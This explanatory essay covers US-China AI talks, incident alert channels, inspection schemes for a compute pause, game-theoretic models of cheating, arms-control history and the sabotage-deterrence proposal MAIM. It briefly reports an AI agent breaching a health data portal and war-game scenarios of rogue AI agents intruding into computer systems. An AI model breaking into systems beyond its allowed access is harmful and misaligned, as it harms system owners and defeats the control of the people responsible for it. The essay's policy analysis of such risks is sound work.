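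American and Chinese officials had already met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI, after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to such talks near San Francisco the previous year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

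The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials a system of incident alerts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agenda left out chip controls, the subject that had derailed the talks in Switzerland. Trump and Xi announced a dialogue and an incident channel after their Washington summit five days later.

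The two governments described these arrangements differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders chose it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Subjects | Serious incidents, tests before release, human judgement | The risks and benefits of AI |
| Place in diplomacy | A new dialogue, begun on Trump's orders | Part of existing trade talks, with the UN as the main forum for AI rules |
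| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The United States and China both confirm that they agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and another meeting. Only the Americans mention tests before release. In November, Bessent said he expected to exchange "best practices" for such tests, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the Chinese summary did not list this work. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue within the trade talks. That gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials, but it could also make AI safety depend on the tariff dispute.

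An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack, a mistake that worried players in RAND's war game about rogue AI agents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems. Australia's government said this had already happened there, when an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal.

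A government must know about an incident before it can send such an alert. Triolo said each country would need a domestic rule requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to handle the messages. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after a warning.

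The two sides were due to meet again on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear whether they did, and no agreement seems to have become public by early December. Gilad Abiri, who coined the phrase "Regulation Sacrifice", had suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the meeting cover what developers must do before they release a system.

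After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. It is broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither side put it in writing. The Chinese summary mentioned human control of AI but not armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, and nobody has answered.

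Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks. Even a successful incident channel would make the race safer without slowing it. If the channel cut the danger in the stag hunt from 15 to 8 percent when one state races alone, and from 20 to 13 percent when both race, each state would gain by starting a race, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Both would then be better off than if they had raced without the channel, but worse off than if both had paused.

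### How inspectors could check a pause

A state that cannot trust its rival might still agree to a pause if it could check that the rival was complying. Checking would probably start with chips, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them.

Each country would first declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are. Inspectors could check the declaration against sales records. This would work fairly well for American-designed chips, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, but less well for Chinese chips, because inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. American export controls have encouraged China to build more of its own chips, which will make the count harder.

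Next, inspectors would look for undeclared data centres. A powerful AI chip uses about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its server and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 such chips therefore needs about 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. It also needs power lines and large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and the developer later gives inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors pick a few snapshots at random, repeat the training between them and check that the results match. They can examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a developer used 10 percent of its chips for a forbidden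 project, a sample of 20 would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent.

A small secret site would be much harder to find than a large one, but it would also be slow. If 100,000 chips could train a certain model in three months, 10,000 smuggled chips would need 30 months. But better methods would shorten this. If researchers halved the computing power needed, the site would finish in 15 months. Inspectors can't count improvements in methods the way they count chips, and a country could keep making them during a pause with little more than a few researchers and a modest number of computers.

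A developer could also disguise the use of declared chips. A data centre that appears to be answering customers' questions might be producing text to train the next model. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the software closely, which would expose the developer's secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much that the other side becomes less safe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the United States and China start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

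### An agreement that gets harder to keep

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause that uses most of these checks. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan concludes that each side would find it harder to deter cheating the longer such a pause lasted.

He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it resumes racing and the rival gets 1. Compared with keeping the agreement, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it gets away with it and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

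"In time" means before the cheat catches up with the leader's frozen capability. Suppose the inspectors would expose a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the cheat needs *w* months to catch up. The chance that they expose it in time is

1 − exp(−*mw*)

and this reaches 32 percent when *m* is 0.383/*w*. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the countries need. It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips for ordinary commercial use. A secret programme that starts later can use all those extra chips.

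In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed, *m* | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 1.50 |
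| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which inspectors can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from ever starting. These periods are all much shorter than the five years of Plan A. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips could last longer, but it would hold back every other use of AI.

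Even at the start of the pause, the calculated level of monitoring only makes cheating unattractive on average. A country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success. To cut this chance to 10 percent, governments would need six times as much monitoring at the start. That would cost each of them about 5.2, over three times what the agreement is worth.

An agreement to slow down is harder to police when the rivals are more equal. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and monitoring would cost too much from the first day. Chip controls on China would therefore make an agreement easier for the United States to police, but they would also confirm the Chinese suspicion that American talk of safety is a trap.

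No evidence exists to set the payoffs, so Gan chose them for illustration, and his dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his example, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of AI first after resuming. If only that final level matters, the follower would gain nothing by cheating, and the countries could tolerate much weaker monitoring. His finding that growing computing power shortens the warning time is more reliable than any of his numbers.

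### Missiles and microbes

Enemies have sometimes kept agreements that they could check. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their launchers for long-range missiles. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide the launchers. A 1987 treaty also let inspectors onto missile sites in both countries.

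SALT I also shows that a race can move to whatever an agreement leaves out. The two sides limited launchers because satellites could detect them. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and they added thousands over the following decade. A limit on chips could similarly lead AI developers to work harder on better methods, which inspectors would find much harder to detect.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also agreed in 1972, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the leak had come from the military. The West learned how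 large the programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist who had worked on it defected in 1989.

An AI agreement would be most reliable while frontier AI still needed enormous data centres, which, like missile silos, are expensive, immobile and visible from space. Algorithms are harder to monitor because, like microbes, they take up little space and have both good and bad uses. If developers learned to build dangerous AI with a few thousand chips, verification would depend on defectors and luck, as it did with Soviet anthrax.

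Detecting a violation is not enough. Gan cites an American assessment of START, a later missile treaty, that listed three separate tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time. A country that cheated with a few extra missiles could not quickly overturn the nuclear balance, so the other side had years to respond, compared with a few months in Gan's AI example.

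Rendall and colleagues mention a more drastic idea, an international monopoly on advanced AI research, which would leave no national programmes to inspect. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. It wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first. The country leading in AI would also have to decide when to give up its advantage, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI monopoly to meet the same obstacles as atomic control.

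### Threatening to sabotage the winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. The three argue that no major power would tolerate a rival building an AI that could dominate it, and that AI projects are easy to damage. Each state can therefore deter the others from seeking dominance by threatening to disable their AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

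A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Katzke and Futerman fear that racing would lead to these attacks, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the prospect of them will stop states from racing for superintelligence.

In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, a state that races alone expects to gain 4.5. If sabotage only returned it to where it started, it would lose nothing by trying, so the threat would not deter it. If it would instead lose 5 in wrecked equipment, it would hold back if it thought the chance of sabotage was above 47 percent. The threat must also be credible. Suppose sabotage by B would always stop A's project and return B to a payoff of 0, unless it started a war, in which case B would lose 100. If B raced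 instead, it would expect to lose 10, so it would prefer sabotage only if the chance of war were below 10 percent.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not see what a rival is doing. A country that watches only data centres and chips could miss an important advance in methods, or attack because it mistook an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Its defenders usually reply that a state doesn't need perfect knowledge, because the largest projects need huge data centres and spies can target thousands of employees and poorly protected company networks. This is convincing for the projects of 2026, but would be less so if companies improved their security, which they also need to do to keep criminals from stealing their AI.

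States would also have to agree on what deserves an attack. With nuclear weapons, a launch is an obvious threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people and so improves itself very fast. But companies are automating their research gradually, so no single day will mark the start of a recursion. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that states would need to set the threshold earlier, while they still had time to act. An earlier threshold would make surprise less likely, but it would cover more ordinary commercial work, and rivals might not believe a threat to bomb such work.

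The worst danger is escalation, because a nuclear power whose data centres were attacked might retaliate against more than data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states explain in advance how they would respond and in what order, build data centres away from cities, and let one another inspect projects so that nobody attacks by mistake. They think rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, so it is better to settle the rules beforehand. That is a good reason to discuss the rules, but leaders might still not follow them in a crisis.

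A threat of sabotage could make a verified agreement easier to maintain. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating can only start racing again. If it could also disable the rival's project and reduce the rival's payoff from 1 to 0, a 22 percent chance of catching the cheating in time would be enough to deter it, instead of 32 percent. But the same threat could discourage governments from using the incident channel. A government that reported losing control of an AI system would reveal to its rival which project was dangerous and perhaps where it was, so it might decide it was safer not to report the incident.
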